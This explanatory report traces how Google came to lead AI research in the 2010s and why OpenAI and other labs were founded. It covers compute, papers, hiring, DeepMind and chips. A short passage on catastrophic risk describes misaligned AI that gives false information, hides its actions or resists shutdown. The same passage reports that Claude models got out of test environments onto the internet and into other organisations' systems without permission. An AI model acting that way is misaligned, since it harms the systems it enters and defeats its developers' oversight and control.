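# Google's dominance of AI research in the 2010s and why rivals founded competing labs

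## The firms, the terms and the order of events

For most of the 2010s Google led the world in artificial intelligence (AI) research. It had more computing power than any other firm, employed more of the leading researchers and published more of the papers that others built on. In 2014 it also bought DeepMind, a London lab whose founders wanted to build machines with general intelligence. Some people in the technology industry thought it was dangerous for one company to be so dominant. That fear was among the reasons Elon Musk, Sam Altman and their colleagues gave for founding OpenAI in 2015. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, partly because it was worried about Google's lead. More labs followed, some founded in response to OpenAI.

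This history raises the questions of how one firm came to lead, why others founded labs against it, and how the resulting competition affects the speed and safety of AI development. Opinions differ most about safety. A second strong lab may check the power of the first, but it may also push both to hurry. Such competition is an AI race when arriving first brings a reward, so that each developer gains by going faster. For example, a company that holds back a model for extra testing can lose customers to a less cautious rival, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on advanced AI guided by more than 100 experts. Several leading developers have adopted common safety measures anyway, but there is little evidence so far on how well these work over the long term.

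### Deep learning and the 2012 ImageNet result

Deep learning is a way of getting a computer to perform a task by giving it examples instead of written instructions. The program is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. Researchers call these strengths weights, or parameters. During training, the computer runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this process over a very large number of examples. In a network for recognising photographs, the first layers come to respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects, without a programmer specifying any of those features.

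Many groups worked on such networks in the 1980s, but the results disappointed their advocates. As late as 2012, most computer vision specialists believed that people had to design vision systems by hand, using their understanding of the task. In the preface to a reprint of their 2012 paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) recall that the leading vision conference rejected a paper by the neural network researcher Yann LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

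In 2012 the three, then at the University of Toronto, entered a network in an annual contest that used ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. Contestants trained their programs on about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories, then tested them on new images. The usual score was the share of images for which a program's five best guesses did not include the correct label. The Toronto entry missed on 15.3% of them and the runner-up on 26.2%. Averaging the predictions of seven networks lowered the winning error rate, but a single network still achieved about 18%.

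How the team had reached this result mattered to companies as much as the score. The network had 60 million parameters and trained for five or six days on two graphics cards sold for video games. When the researchers removed a layer, accuracy fell. Their experiments all suggested that faster chips and bigger datasets would improve the results further, even without a new idea. A firm with money could therefore expect to buy better performance, which is not true of most research. Vision researchers switched to deep networks within a year or two, and Google, Facebook, Microsoft and the Chinese search company Baidu used them widely. By 2015, error rates had fallen by another factor of three, as Krizhevsky and colleagues note.

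Advances in language came later. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, a network design that most of today's leading systems use. Its central mechanism, attention, helps the network pick out the most important parts of an input, such as the words that determine a sentence's meaning. A large language model is a network, nearly always a transformer, that developers first train on enormous amounts of text and then refine for particular uses. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, combines such models with a chat window, web access and other software.

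### Training compute and the frontier

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. (The similar abbreviation FLOPS usually refers to operations per second, the speed of a chip.)

A rough calculation for the 2012 network shows where such numbers come from. Running one image through it takes about 1.4 billion operations. Training takes about three times that for each image, because the computer must also work backwards through the network to find out how each weight should change. The team went through its 1.2 million images about 90 times, which brings the total to roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, estimate 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, or about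 forty million times as much.

Nearly all of this work runs on specialised chips. Graphics processing units (GPUs) began as hardware for video games and suit neural networks because they carry out many simple operations at once. Google designs tensor processing units (TPUs) for its own use in the same kind of calculation. The first stage of training a leading model, which requires the most computation, now uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

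A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time, and a frontier lab is an organisation that builds such models. A lab that stops training new models soon loses this status, and the expense of training keeps the number of frontier labs small. Training compute is a fair guide to which labs were at the frontier in the 2010s, when larger training runs accounted for most of the progress. It has been a weaker guide since about 2025, because developers now get more of their gains from refining a model after its initial training and from letting it compute for longer before it answers.

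### General intelligence, catastrophe and safety frameworks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. There is no agreed test for it, and people in the field use the term loosely. DeepMind and OpenAI both made AGI their goal when many researchers thought it was remote. Someone who expects AGI within a few decades would think it matters far more which company builds it first than which company has the best search engine.

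Some researchers also think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, a concern that Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good raised in the early years of computing. Developers train a system's behaviour but cannot read its aims off the finished network. The system may therefore end up with goals that conflict with what its developers intended, which researchers call misalignment. A misaligned system might give false information, conceal what it does or resist being shut down, since its developers would otherwise correct it. If it were capable enough, people might permanently lose control of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for this outcome: the system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity.

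Experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is. Some regard even human extinction as plausible. Others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The assessment in February 2026 was that existing systems could not cause a loss of control, although they had become better at working on their own and at telling a test from real use. Later that year Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed testing incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. These incidents fall short of loss of control as the experts define it, where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly, but they show that models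 can get outside the limits their developers intended.

Catastrophe could also come from people misusing a system that works as intended. In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out, through testing, that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

A safety framework is a lab's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Many of these are if-then rules. For example, if tests show that a model could give a novice real help in making a pathogen, the lab will restrict access or add safeguards before release. At least 12 companies had a framework by November 2025, more than double the number at the start of that year, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Companies write their own frameworks, and they differ over which risks to cover,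 where to set the thresholds and what should happen when a model crosses one. A few jurisdictions have started to turn parts of this practice into law, but a framework is still mostly a statement of what a lab intends to do, and the lab can revise it.

### The organisations and the people

Google, which became part of a new holding company called Alphabet in 2015, had two main AI groups during the decade. Google Brain, its in-house deep learning team, started in California in 2011. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Google bought DeepMind while Larry Page, a Google co-founder, was chief executive, but the lab stayed in London and kept a good deal of independence. Google merged the two groups in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. Hassabis is now its chairman.

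OpenAI began as a nonprofit lab in San Francisco. In 2025 it restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, under the control of the nonprofit. Four of its founders matter most here:

- Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, is OpenAI's chief executive.
- Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, was one of the lab's main early funders. He later left its board over a conflict of interest with Tesla's own AI work, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026).
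- Greg Brockman came from the payments company Stripe and is OpenAI's president.
- Ilya Sutskever, one of the three authors of the 2012 ImageNet paper, left Google Brain to become OpenAI's research director.

Sutskever's move is visible in the 2017 reprint of that paper, which lists his two co-authors at Google and him at OpenAI.

Microsoft, the software company, has been OpenAI's partner and a major investor since 2019. Former OpenAI employees founded the lab Anthropic in 2021. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had worked at Google Brain before he led research at OpenAI. Musk launched xAI in 2023 to compete directly with OpenAI, and it now belongs to SpaceX, as The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reports. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and is led by Mark Zuckerberg, has run a large AI research group since 2013. Cottier and colleagues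 rank it with Google and OpenAI among the most influential companies in AI research, though its largest training runs consistently trailed the frontier up to 2023.

### Timeline

- 2011: Google starts the research team that becomes Google Brain.
- 2012: The Toronto network wins the ImageNet contest by a wide margin.
- January 2014: Google buys DeepMind.
- December 2015: Altman, Musk, Brockman, Sutskever and others announce OpenAI.
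- June 2017: Google researchers publish the transformer.
- July 2019: Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI.
- 2021: Amodei and other former OpenAI employees found Anthropic.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- April 2023: Google merges Google Brain and DeepMind.
- July 2023: Musk announces xAI.
- 18 May 2026: A judge dismisses Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI after a jury finds that he sued too late.
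- 29 September 2026: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia sign a voluntary safety accord with the White House.
- 31 December 2026: The deadline by which the signatories have agreed to hire outside auditors, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

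## How far ahead Google was, and by which measures

Google was far ahead of every rival in the 2010s by some measures and level with them by others. For much of the decade, its labs carried out the largest training runs that any company had disclosed. By 2019 it had more papers at the main machine learning conferences than any university or other company. Its researchers also devised more of the techniques behind large language models than any other company's did. However, Google's share of papers at the main conferences was only around a tenth, and Microsoft published more AI research over the period as a whole.

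### Papers and citations

The broadest comparison of companies is by Cottier and colleagues. They chose 25 firms with many highly cited papers or notable AI systems, then dropped two that qualified only because of a single outlier. They collected 66,175 papers on AI or machine learning from OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work. Each paper had an author at one of the remaining 23 firms and appeared between January 2010 and June 2023. A joint paper counts in full for each firm involved, but this hardly affects the totals because fewer than 4% of the papers were joint.

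The researchers counted DeepMind separately from Google, so their figures for Google leave out its best-known lab. They counted citations only from the year of publication and the next three years, so that older papers would not rank higher just because they had had more time to be cited.

| Company | Papers, 2010 to mid-2023 | Average citations per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 14,550 | 23 |
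| Google, without DeepMind | 10,094 | 43 |
| Meta | 3,329 | 56 |
| Baidu | 1,920 | 19 |
| DeepMind | 755 | 91 |
| OpenAI | 163 | 125 |

Microsoft published far more papers than Google, even with DeepMind's 755 added to Google's total. IBM also published more than Google between 2010 and 2016, but other researchers cited Google's papers more often. Multiplying the two columns gives Google roughly 430,000 citations and Microsoft 330,000. This lead depends partly on the time limit, because Cottier and colleagues found no significant difference between the two companies when they counted all citations to date. Google and Microsoft were therefore joint leaders in published research, and Google's papers had more influence on average.

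The two small labs, OpenAI and DeepMind, earned more citations per author than either giant. OpenAI averaged only 31 publishing authors a year, and their work earned 96 citations per author, compared with 47 at DeepMind and 26 at Microsoft. With so few authors, OpenAI's average is sensitive to errors in the OpenAlex catalogue. OpenAlex had missed about half of OpenAI's papers, and the average was 163 until the researchers added them by hand. The researchers also removed the 2017 reprint of Sutskever's ImageNet paper, which had more than 18,000 citations and had been wrongly credited to OpenAI.

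Another error runs in the opposite direction. Semantic Scholar, another citation database, records about twice as many citations as OpenAlex does for Google and Microsoft, but 3.6 times as many for DeepMind and 4.2 times as many for OpenAI. If Semantic Scholar's counts are more accurate, the table understates the small labs' influence.

Chinese companies published many papers in these years but had less influence. Huawei ranked fourth by number of papers and Tencent sixth, yet both received far fewer citations per author than Google or Microsoft. Tencent's citations per author rose sharply after 2016, to about Microsoft's level.

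### Training compute

Cottier and colleagues compared companies' computing power by the largest training run each had made public. Google's labs led for much of the 2010s, and DeepMind set the record with AlphaGo, its series of programs for playing the board game Go. OpenAI matched that record within a few years of its founding.

The growth rates explain how a newcomer could do this. Google's largest run grew about ten-million-fold over eleven years, or just over fourfold a year. OpenAI's grew about a million-fold in six years, or tenfold a year. Notable AI systems grew about four-thousand-fold over six years, or about fourfold a year, so Google's pace was close to the field's average, although it started from a higher level.

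By mid-2023 Google had lost this lead. Its largest known training run, for the language model PaLM 2, used an estimated 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's GPT-4 had used nearly three times as much. Claude 2, from the two-year-old Anthropic, was third at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

These figures are estimates, and they cover only the systems that companies chose to disclose. They measure the computing used to train one model, not the number of chips a company owned. A company with an enormous stock of chips, as Google had, can fall behind on this measure if it divides them among many projects while a smaller rival uses nearly all of its chips for a single training run.

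### Ideas that other companies adopted

Citations measure influence only roughly, because researchers cite work for many reasons besides using it. Cottier and colleagues therefore also asked whose inventions went into large language models. They listed the techniques described in a published survey of such models and traced each one to the paper that introduced it. They then checked which of those techniques were used in each of the ten largest language models with public documentation as of June 2023.

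This left 26 techniques that came at least partly from a company and appeared in at least one of the ten models. Google, again excluding DeepMind, originated 14 of them, OpenAI five and Meta three. Counted once for each model that used them, Google's techniques appeared 55 times, OpenAI's 19 times and Meta's 13 times. Google's contributions included the transformer and layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a stable range during training. One of OpenAI's was putting worked examples in a model's prompt so that it picks up a task without further training.

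Google's use of its own inventions can explain only part of its high score, because six of the ten models came from outside Google and DeepMind, including some from Meta, Baidu and Huawei.

The list has other weaknesses. Three of Google's 14 techniques come from the transformer paper, so one very successful paper counts three times. None of the ten models is OpenAI's, because OpenAI had not published enough about GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 for anyone to tell which techniques they used. Cottier and colleagues call their choices somewhat arbitrary and ask readers to treat this part of their study with particular caution. If the list left out the technique of giving examples, for instance, Meta would overtake OpenAI for second place, but Google would stay first after changes of that size.

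Google's lead over other companies was probably clearest in published research, where it lasted longer than in training compute. This lead did little to hold rivals back, because publication let other firms build on research they had not paid for, a benefit economists call a spillover.

Google was less dominant in software tools. By 2021, the two most popular packages for building neural networks were TensorFlow, from Google Brain, and PyTorch, from Facebook.

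### People, and industry against universities

No public record lists every AI researcher and employer, so people usually estimate where the talent was from the affiliations that authors give on their papers. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2019 Venue Overview* counts these for NeurIPS, the largest of the three main machine learning conferences. Google comes first with 309 author affiliations, followed by MIT with 220, Stanford with 185 and Carnegie Mellon with 178. Microsoft has 169 and DeepMind 152. Together, Google and DeepMind have about twice as many as MIT.

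The gap was wider at ICML. Paper Copilot's *ICML 2019 Venue Overview* lists 280 affiliations for Google and 81 for DeepMind, compared with 98 for Berkeley, the leading university, and 78 for Microsoft. These tallies cover people who wrote conference papers and exclude engineers who built systems without publishing.

Many of the companies' researchers had come from universities. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) tracked careers through the affiliations on about 786,000 AI papers from 2000 to 2020. It found a growing net flow of researchers from universities to companies, above all from elite universities to technology firms such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook. Researchers who worked on deep learning, or whose papers had more impact, were more likely to move.

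The same researchers also compared each person who moved to industry with a similar one who stayed at a university. Those who moved gained influence at first, as measured by citations, but the gain shrank the longer they stayed in industry. The comparison cannot fully separate the effect of the job from differences between the people who take it, but it suggests that hiring a well-known scientist brought a company less lasting academic influence than expected from the scientist's earlier record.

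Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured the wider shift of AI research to industry in the journal *Science* in 2023. Eastwood reports their main results in *Study*, an article for MIT's business school. About 70% of people with a doctorate in AI were taking jobs in industry, up from 20% two decades earlier. Companies built the year's largest AI model, by number of parameters, 96% of the time, and their models were on average 29 times as large as those from universities. Companies also produced 91% of the leading benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to measure progress.

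Google was ahead in large part because of money. Eastwood notes that US government agencies other than the Department of Defense gave universities $1.5 billion for AI research in 2021. Google had spent the same amount on DeepMind alone in 2019.

These results describe industry as a whole, though they are sometimes taken as evidence of Google's dominance. In 2019 a university could not realistically hope to train the largest models, but another company or a new lab with rich backers could.

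### Did Google own a third of all research?

In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI the year before to run AI at Tesla, emailed Musk a count he had found of the papers each institution had submitted to that year's ICLR, a deep learning conference. Google had submitted 83. Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and MIT came next, with 20 to 30 each. Later that day, in an email about whether OpenAI could compete, he told Musk that Google owned "about a third of all research".

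His own figures do not support a share of one third. ICLR received more than 900 submissions, so Google's 83 papers were less than a tenth of the total. Even if the 83 excluded DeepMind, and DeepMind submitted just as many, the two together would have had less than a fifth.

Submissions also include rejected papers, so accepted papers are a better measure. Jurowetzki and colleagues report that Google had 167 papers at NeurIPS in 2019 and Stanford, in second place, had 82. These are fractional counts, which divide each paper among its authors. If three of a paper's four authors work at Google and the fourth at Stanford, Google gets three quarters of a paper and Stanford one quarter. A full count would give each one paper.

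In 2019, the NeurIPS conference accepted 1,428 of 6,743 submitted papers. Google had the most, but its 167 papers were only 11.7% of those accepted. Stanford came second with 82 (5.7%), about half as many.

The fractional count of 167 probably includes DeepMind. In its announcement, Google (2019) said that its staff had co-authored more than 120 of the accepted papers. An institution's fractional count cannot exceed its full count, so the 167 must cover more of the company than the announcement did. If it does include DeepMind, 11.7% is the share for Google with all its labs, and no large lab is left out that could raise it towards a third.

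The claim also fails when only companies are counted, since Google and DeepMind together account for about 16% of the company papers that Cottier and colleagues collected. Google's share exceeds a third only for language-model techniques, where it originated 14 of 26. However, that list excludes purely academic inventions and includes several techniques that date from after Karpathy's email.

Karpathy was right that no other institution came close to Google at the conference he cited, but in his email to Musk he overstated Google's share of the research about threefold. He had also warned Musk that paper counts are an imperfect measure, since companies differ in how much they care about publishing. Musk forwarded the email to OpenAI's leaders a few hours later and commented that Karpathy was exactly right.

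### The same measures in 2025 and 2026

Google has a much smaller share of conference papers today. Google (2025) counted over 175 accepted papers at NeurIPS 2025, including Google DeepMind's. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* lists 5,275 accepted papers, so Google contributed to a little over 3% of them. In 2019 its share was at least 8%, based on Google's own announcement, which probably left DeepMind out. The conference grew almost fourfold between those years, and most of the additional papers came from elsewhere, though Google's output did not fall.

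A large part of the growth came from China. Tsinghua University in Beijing had the most author affiliations at NeurIPS 2025, with 859. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) looked at every accepted paper and concluded that Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco increasingly shape the leading research.

Tsinghua also came first at ICLR 2026, the same conference Karpathy had used. It had 332 of just over 5,000 accepted papers, roughly twice as many as Stanford, according to South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026). Google's total was similar to those of other American and Chinese companies, including Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia, Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Tencent.

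How far China leads depends on the counting method. The figures come from Dmytro Lopushanskyy, a computer scientist who published his full dataset. With full counts, mainland China had about 44% of the papers and the United States about 32%. With fractional counts, the two were almost level, at 28.1% and 28.3%. American institutions did better among the papers that reviewers rated highest. AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026) reports that they contributed about 40% of the talks, which only 4% of papers earn, and Chinese institutions about 30%. By either method, no single institution now stands out as Google did in 2019.

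Papers have also become a poorer guide to which company has the best AI, because labs disclose less about their strongest models. Researchers now compare the models themselves. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score for each model. GPT-4 held first place on it for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. Between then and the summer of 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times, and a model typically kept it for about seven weeks. The longest lead after GPT-4's lasted just over three months and also belonged to OpenAI, so no Google model led for longer than that.

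In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the index, up from the previous record of 169 by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Later that month OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2.

Google does better on some other tests. Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a different combined index, run by the firm Artificial Analysis, PYMNTS reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The lead was narrow, and with Claude Fable 5.2 on its second-highest effort setting, the top models all scored 62, according to the AI commentator thezvi in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

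The ranking also depends on the kind of work. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Gemini 4 Carbon led on routine business tasks, with 53.9% against 51.4% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra. It came last of the three on a test of long programming tasks, with 61.2% against 69.9% and 65.5%.

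## How advertising profits, computing power and hiring built Google's lead

Google paid for its AI research with advertising profits, and the research improved the products that carried the advertisements. This cycle let Google outspend universities and start-ups for most of the 2010s. However, a few other technology companies could fund research this way too. Many ideas from Google's researchers were also slow to reach its products.

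### From advertising to research and back

In 2016 advertisers paid Google $79.4 billion, which was 88% of Alphabet's revenue, according to its *2016 Annual Report*. About four fifths came from advertisements on Google's own services, such as Search and YouTube. Alphabet spent $13.9 billion on research and development of every kind and still made a net profit of $19.5 billion. It also invested $10.2 billion in data centres, property and equipment. It ended the year with $86.3 billion in cash and securities, and it had never paid its shareholders a dividend.

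Some of this money went into research that improved Google's products. According to the annual report, machine learning let people search by voice, translate web pages and find a particular person in their photographs, and it improved recommendations on YouTube. In 2016 Google replaced its older translation software with a neural network that made about 60% fewer errors on average in Google's own tests on simple sentences.

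Better products keep people using Google, which brings in more advertising revenue and more data. When someone skips the first search result and clicks the third, or gives up on a video after ten seconds, Google gets a training example that nobody had to label. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in an annual report that seven of its products, including Search, YouTube, Gmail and Android, each had more than a billion monthly users.

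How much AI added to Google's profits is unclear. Larry Page told shareholders that the company was already seeing "significant dividends" from machine learning, but gave no figure. The annual report attributes the 2016 growth in advertising on Google's own services mainly to mobile search and better advertising formats and delivery. Machine learning may have contributed to both, but the report does not estimate how much.

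### Why size helped

Most of the cost of developing an AI system comes before anyone uses it. If a company with a billion users spends $10 million developing a speech recogniser, the development cost is one cent per user. A start-up with a million users would have to spend $10 per user for the same quality. The cost of running the system grows with the number of users, but the development cost does not. Google could also use the same recogniser in its phones, search engine and video captions, spreading the development cost over several products.

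Researchers and computing power are also complements, so each is worth more to a company that has plenty of the other. In a very simple model, the value of a company's research is its number of researchers multiplied by its computing power. A company with 1 unit of computing power gains 9 units of value by hiring nine more researchers. A company with 10 units of computing power gains 90 from the same nine people, so it can afford to offer them far more. Once it has hired them, it also gains more from extra computers. Real returns fall off sooner than this formula implies, but the model shows why a company already ahead in computing could win bidding contests for people.

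Google Brain began in 2011, when Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor working part-time at Google, teamed up with the Google engineers Jeff Dean and Greg Corrado to train neural networks in Google's data centres. In 2012 their group used 16,000 processor cores to train a network on ten million still images from YouTube. Nobody had labelled the images, but part of the network learned to respond to cats' faces. Few universities could have run that experiment at the time. But a year later Ng's group at Stanford trained a network of similar size on three computers with GPUs, so cheaper hardware could reduce an advantage in computing quite quickly.

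### The auction for DNNresearch

After their success with ImageNet in 2012, Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever formed a company, DNNresearch, which had no products and no plans to make any. According to *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy* (Metz, 2021), Baidu had offered $12 million to hire the three of them for a few years, then agreed to let Hinton seek other offers. He set up the company because technology firms pay far more for a business than for a few new employees.

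Hinton ran the auction by email in December 2012, from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe during the NeurIPS conference. The bidders were Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, which was then two years old, and Hinton did not tell them who else was bidding. Each new bid had to raise the price by at least $1 million, and the auction would end if an hour passed without one. DeepMind could offer only its own shares and soon dropped out. Microsoft left for good at about $22 million. Baidu and Google kept bidding until the price reached $44 million, when Hinton stopped the auction and sold to Google.

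That price was about a day and a half of Google's profit in 2012. Money does not fully explain the outcome, since Hinton stopped the bidding while offers were still rising. According to Metz, he cared more about finding the right home for his research. His bad back also kept him from flying, which made a job with Baidu in China impractical. Google's pitch, as quoted in MIT Technology Review, also included the chance to run models a hundred times bigger than anyone else's. The offer combined his expertise with Google's computers, as the simple model above would suggest.

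Losing did not discourage the other bidders. Kai Yu, the researcher who had brought Baidu into the bidding, believed the auction taught his superiors how important deep learning would become. Google completed the purchase in March 2013, and Hinton later joined the company part-time (Braun, 2014).

### DeepMind, Musk's counter-offer and Facebook's new lab

DeepMind needed a rich backer. Its balance sheet shows £32 million in cash at the end of 2013. Its expenses in 2014, its first year under Google, were £38 million (DeepMind, 2016). At that rate its cash would have lasted about ten months, although it might have spent less if it had stayed independent.

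Google bought the lab in January 2014 for £400 million (roughly $660 million at the time) according to BNN Bloomberg, or $500 million according to Fortune (2023). Either price would have been only about 4% to 5% of Google's 2013 profit.

Facebook had offered more, according to a review of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, but Hassabis, like Hinton, did not take the highest offer. He turned Mark Zuckerberg down because Zuckerberg did not seem to see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing.

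Musk tried to stop the sale. He was an investor in DeepMind, and the same review suggests that his boasts to Page about it may have helped to attract Google's interest. By late 2013 he and Page had fallen out over whether it would matter if machines replaced people. Fortune, drawing on Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, reports that he told Hassabis that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry". He and Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal and a director of DeepMind, also tried to raise money to buy DeepMind themselves, according to Business Insider and *The control key* (2023), an extract from Isaacson's book. DeepMind's accounts for 2014 show that Nosek resigned as a director on 24 January, two days before the sale became public.

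Facebook was starting its own lab at about the same time, which became known as FAIR, for Facebook AI Research. At the NeurIPS conference in December 2013, the company announced that Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University, would lead the lab. Amazon had set up a research group too, Braun noted. *Million-dollar babies* (2016), an article in *The Economist*, cites an estimate by the data firm Quid that technology giants spent about $8.5 billion on AI deals in 2015, four times as much as in 2010. So Google's purchases gave it a head start in a market that several rich companies were already entering.

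### Professors who left universities

Companies also hired academics one at a time. MIT Technology Review judged in 2014 that Google probably had the strongest group of machine learning researchers in industry. It listed Ng, Hinton, the robotics researcher Sebastian Thrun and the language researcher Fernando Pereira among the academics Google had recruited, some of them part-time. Among other well-known academics, Zoubin Ghahramani went to Uber and Ruslan Salakhutdinov to Apple.

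Pay was an obvious attraction. DeepMind spent £473 million on staff and some related costs in 2019, according to ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit*. That is nearly half a million pounds for each of its thousand or so employees. Jurowetzki and colleagues suggest that researchers may also have moved because universities lack the data and computers that deep learning needs, and because companies actively recruited people who worked on the most promising techniques. Their study had no data on salaries, so it could not properly separate the attraction of money from that of better equipment.

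Universities lost teachers as well as researchers. According to Jurowetzki and colleagues, Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin found that departments produced fewer start-ups after their AI professors left for industry. This may have protected the large companies from some future competitors, although there is no evidence that they hired professors for that purpose.

Moving research into companies also gave managers influence over what researchers could publish. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, a leader of Google Brain's AI ethics team, left after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Jurowetzki and colleagues say Google dismissed her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Nearly 7,000 people, including 2,695 Google employees, signed a letter supporting her.

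### The TPU

Google built the TPU, a chip for running neural networks, because its engineers expected these networks to overload its data centres. In 2013 they calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, recognising the speech with neural networks on ordinary processors would require Google to double its computing capacity. Norman Jouppi and his colleagues, who designed the chip, gave this explanation in a 2017 paper. They finished the first version in 15 months, and Google began using it in 2015.

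Running a trained network mostly means multiplying numbers and adding up the results. The first TPU has at its centre a grid of 65,536 small circuits that do this at the same time and pass their results directly to one another. An ordinary processor spends far more of its time and energy fetching instructions and moving data to and from memory. The TPU also saved energy by using less precise numbers, which hardly affected the network's answers. Jouppi's team found that it was 15 to 30 times as fast as the processors and GPUs they compared it with, and did 30 to 80 times as much work per watt.

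The first TPU could run networks but not train them. It mainly made it affordable to put large networks into products with a billion users, including the new translation system. A second version, announced in 2017, could also train them. This made Google less dependent on Nvidia, the main supplier of GPUs, while its rivals still had to buy most of their chips from Nvidia.

### How many GPUs did Google have?

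The best-known figures come from a July 2017 email in which Sutskever, by then at OpenAI, told Musk that Google Brain had about 100,000 GPUs and FAIR had 15,000 to 20,000. He gave no source for these guesses, and he had left Google about a year and a half earlier. He had a reason to stress the gap, because he was arguing that OpenAI needed a lot of money for hardware. He also wrote that Google Brain had ten to a hundred times as many GPUs as anyone else, but his own numbers give it only five to seven times as many as FAIR.

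Google could certainly have afforded 100,000 GPUs. At an assumed $5,000 each, they would have cost $500 million, about 5% of Alphabet's capital spending in 2016. Google probably had a large lead in chips, but the size of the lead is uncertain.

Sutskever also said that earlier that year Google had used about a hundred times the usual amount of computation to have a program design an image classifier, a job that usually takes up much of a researcher's time. A company with enough chips could therefore use them to do some of the work of scarce experts. It could also attempt experiments that others found hard to repeat. Even Microsoft later had trouble reproducing BERT, one of Google's language models.

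### Why Google gave away TensorFlow

Google Brain developed the neural network package TensorFlow for Google's own use, and Google released it for free in November 2015. Earlier packages, such as Theano and Caffe, had come from universities.

Giving the software away helped competitors, but Google had reasons to do so. Jurowetzki and colleagues suggest that companies release such tools partly to make them the standard, which helps sell the cloud computing services that work well with them. Companies can also more easily hire students who have learned their software. Recruiting is also a reason to publish research that others can use, because many scientists want to publish and a lab that forbids it will have trouble hiring them.

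Giving away software helped Google only to a limited extent, because free software made it cheaper for anyone to enter the field and researchers could switch to another package. Many later chose Facebook's PyTorch.

### What DeepMind cost Alphabet

DeepMind was famous for its spending, but the sums were small for its owner. Its filed accounts for 2016 show administrative expenses of £164 million. Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research* breaks down most of this total, listing £104.7 million for staff and related costs and £41.1 million for a service fee that covered property and computer systems. That leaves about £18 million for everything else.

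Quartz's conversions imply a rate of $1.31 to the pound, which makes the total about $215 million. Alphabet's net profit that year was $19,478 million, so the share is:

215 ÷ 19,478 ≈ 1.1%

Alphabet earned that much in about four days. At the average exchange rate for 2016, closer to $1.35, the share is still 1.1%. DeepMind also received £40 million from other Alphabet companies for technical services. If that counts as repayment, the net cost was £124 million, or about 0.8% of Alphabet's profit.

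The true cost may have been higher, because companies in the same group set the prices they charge one another for computing. Expenses grew quickly in later years, according to the accounts.

| Year | Expenses | Revenue | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | £54 million | none | £54 million |
| 2016 | £164 million | £40 million | £94 million |
| 2017 | £334 million | £54 million | £302 million |
| 2018 | £568 million | £103 million | £470 million |
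| 2019 | £717 million | £266 million | £477 million |

The losses differ from expenses minus revenue because they also include items such as tax and interest. In its accounts for both 2017 and 2018, DeepMind attributed the increase in expenses mainly to technical infrastructure, staff and related charges. Even in 2019, its expenses were less than 3% of Alphabet's $34.3 billion profit.

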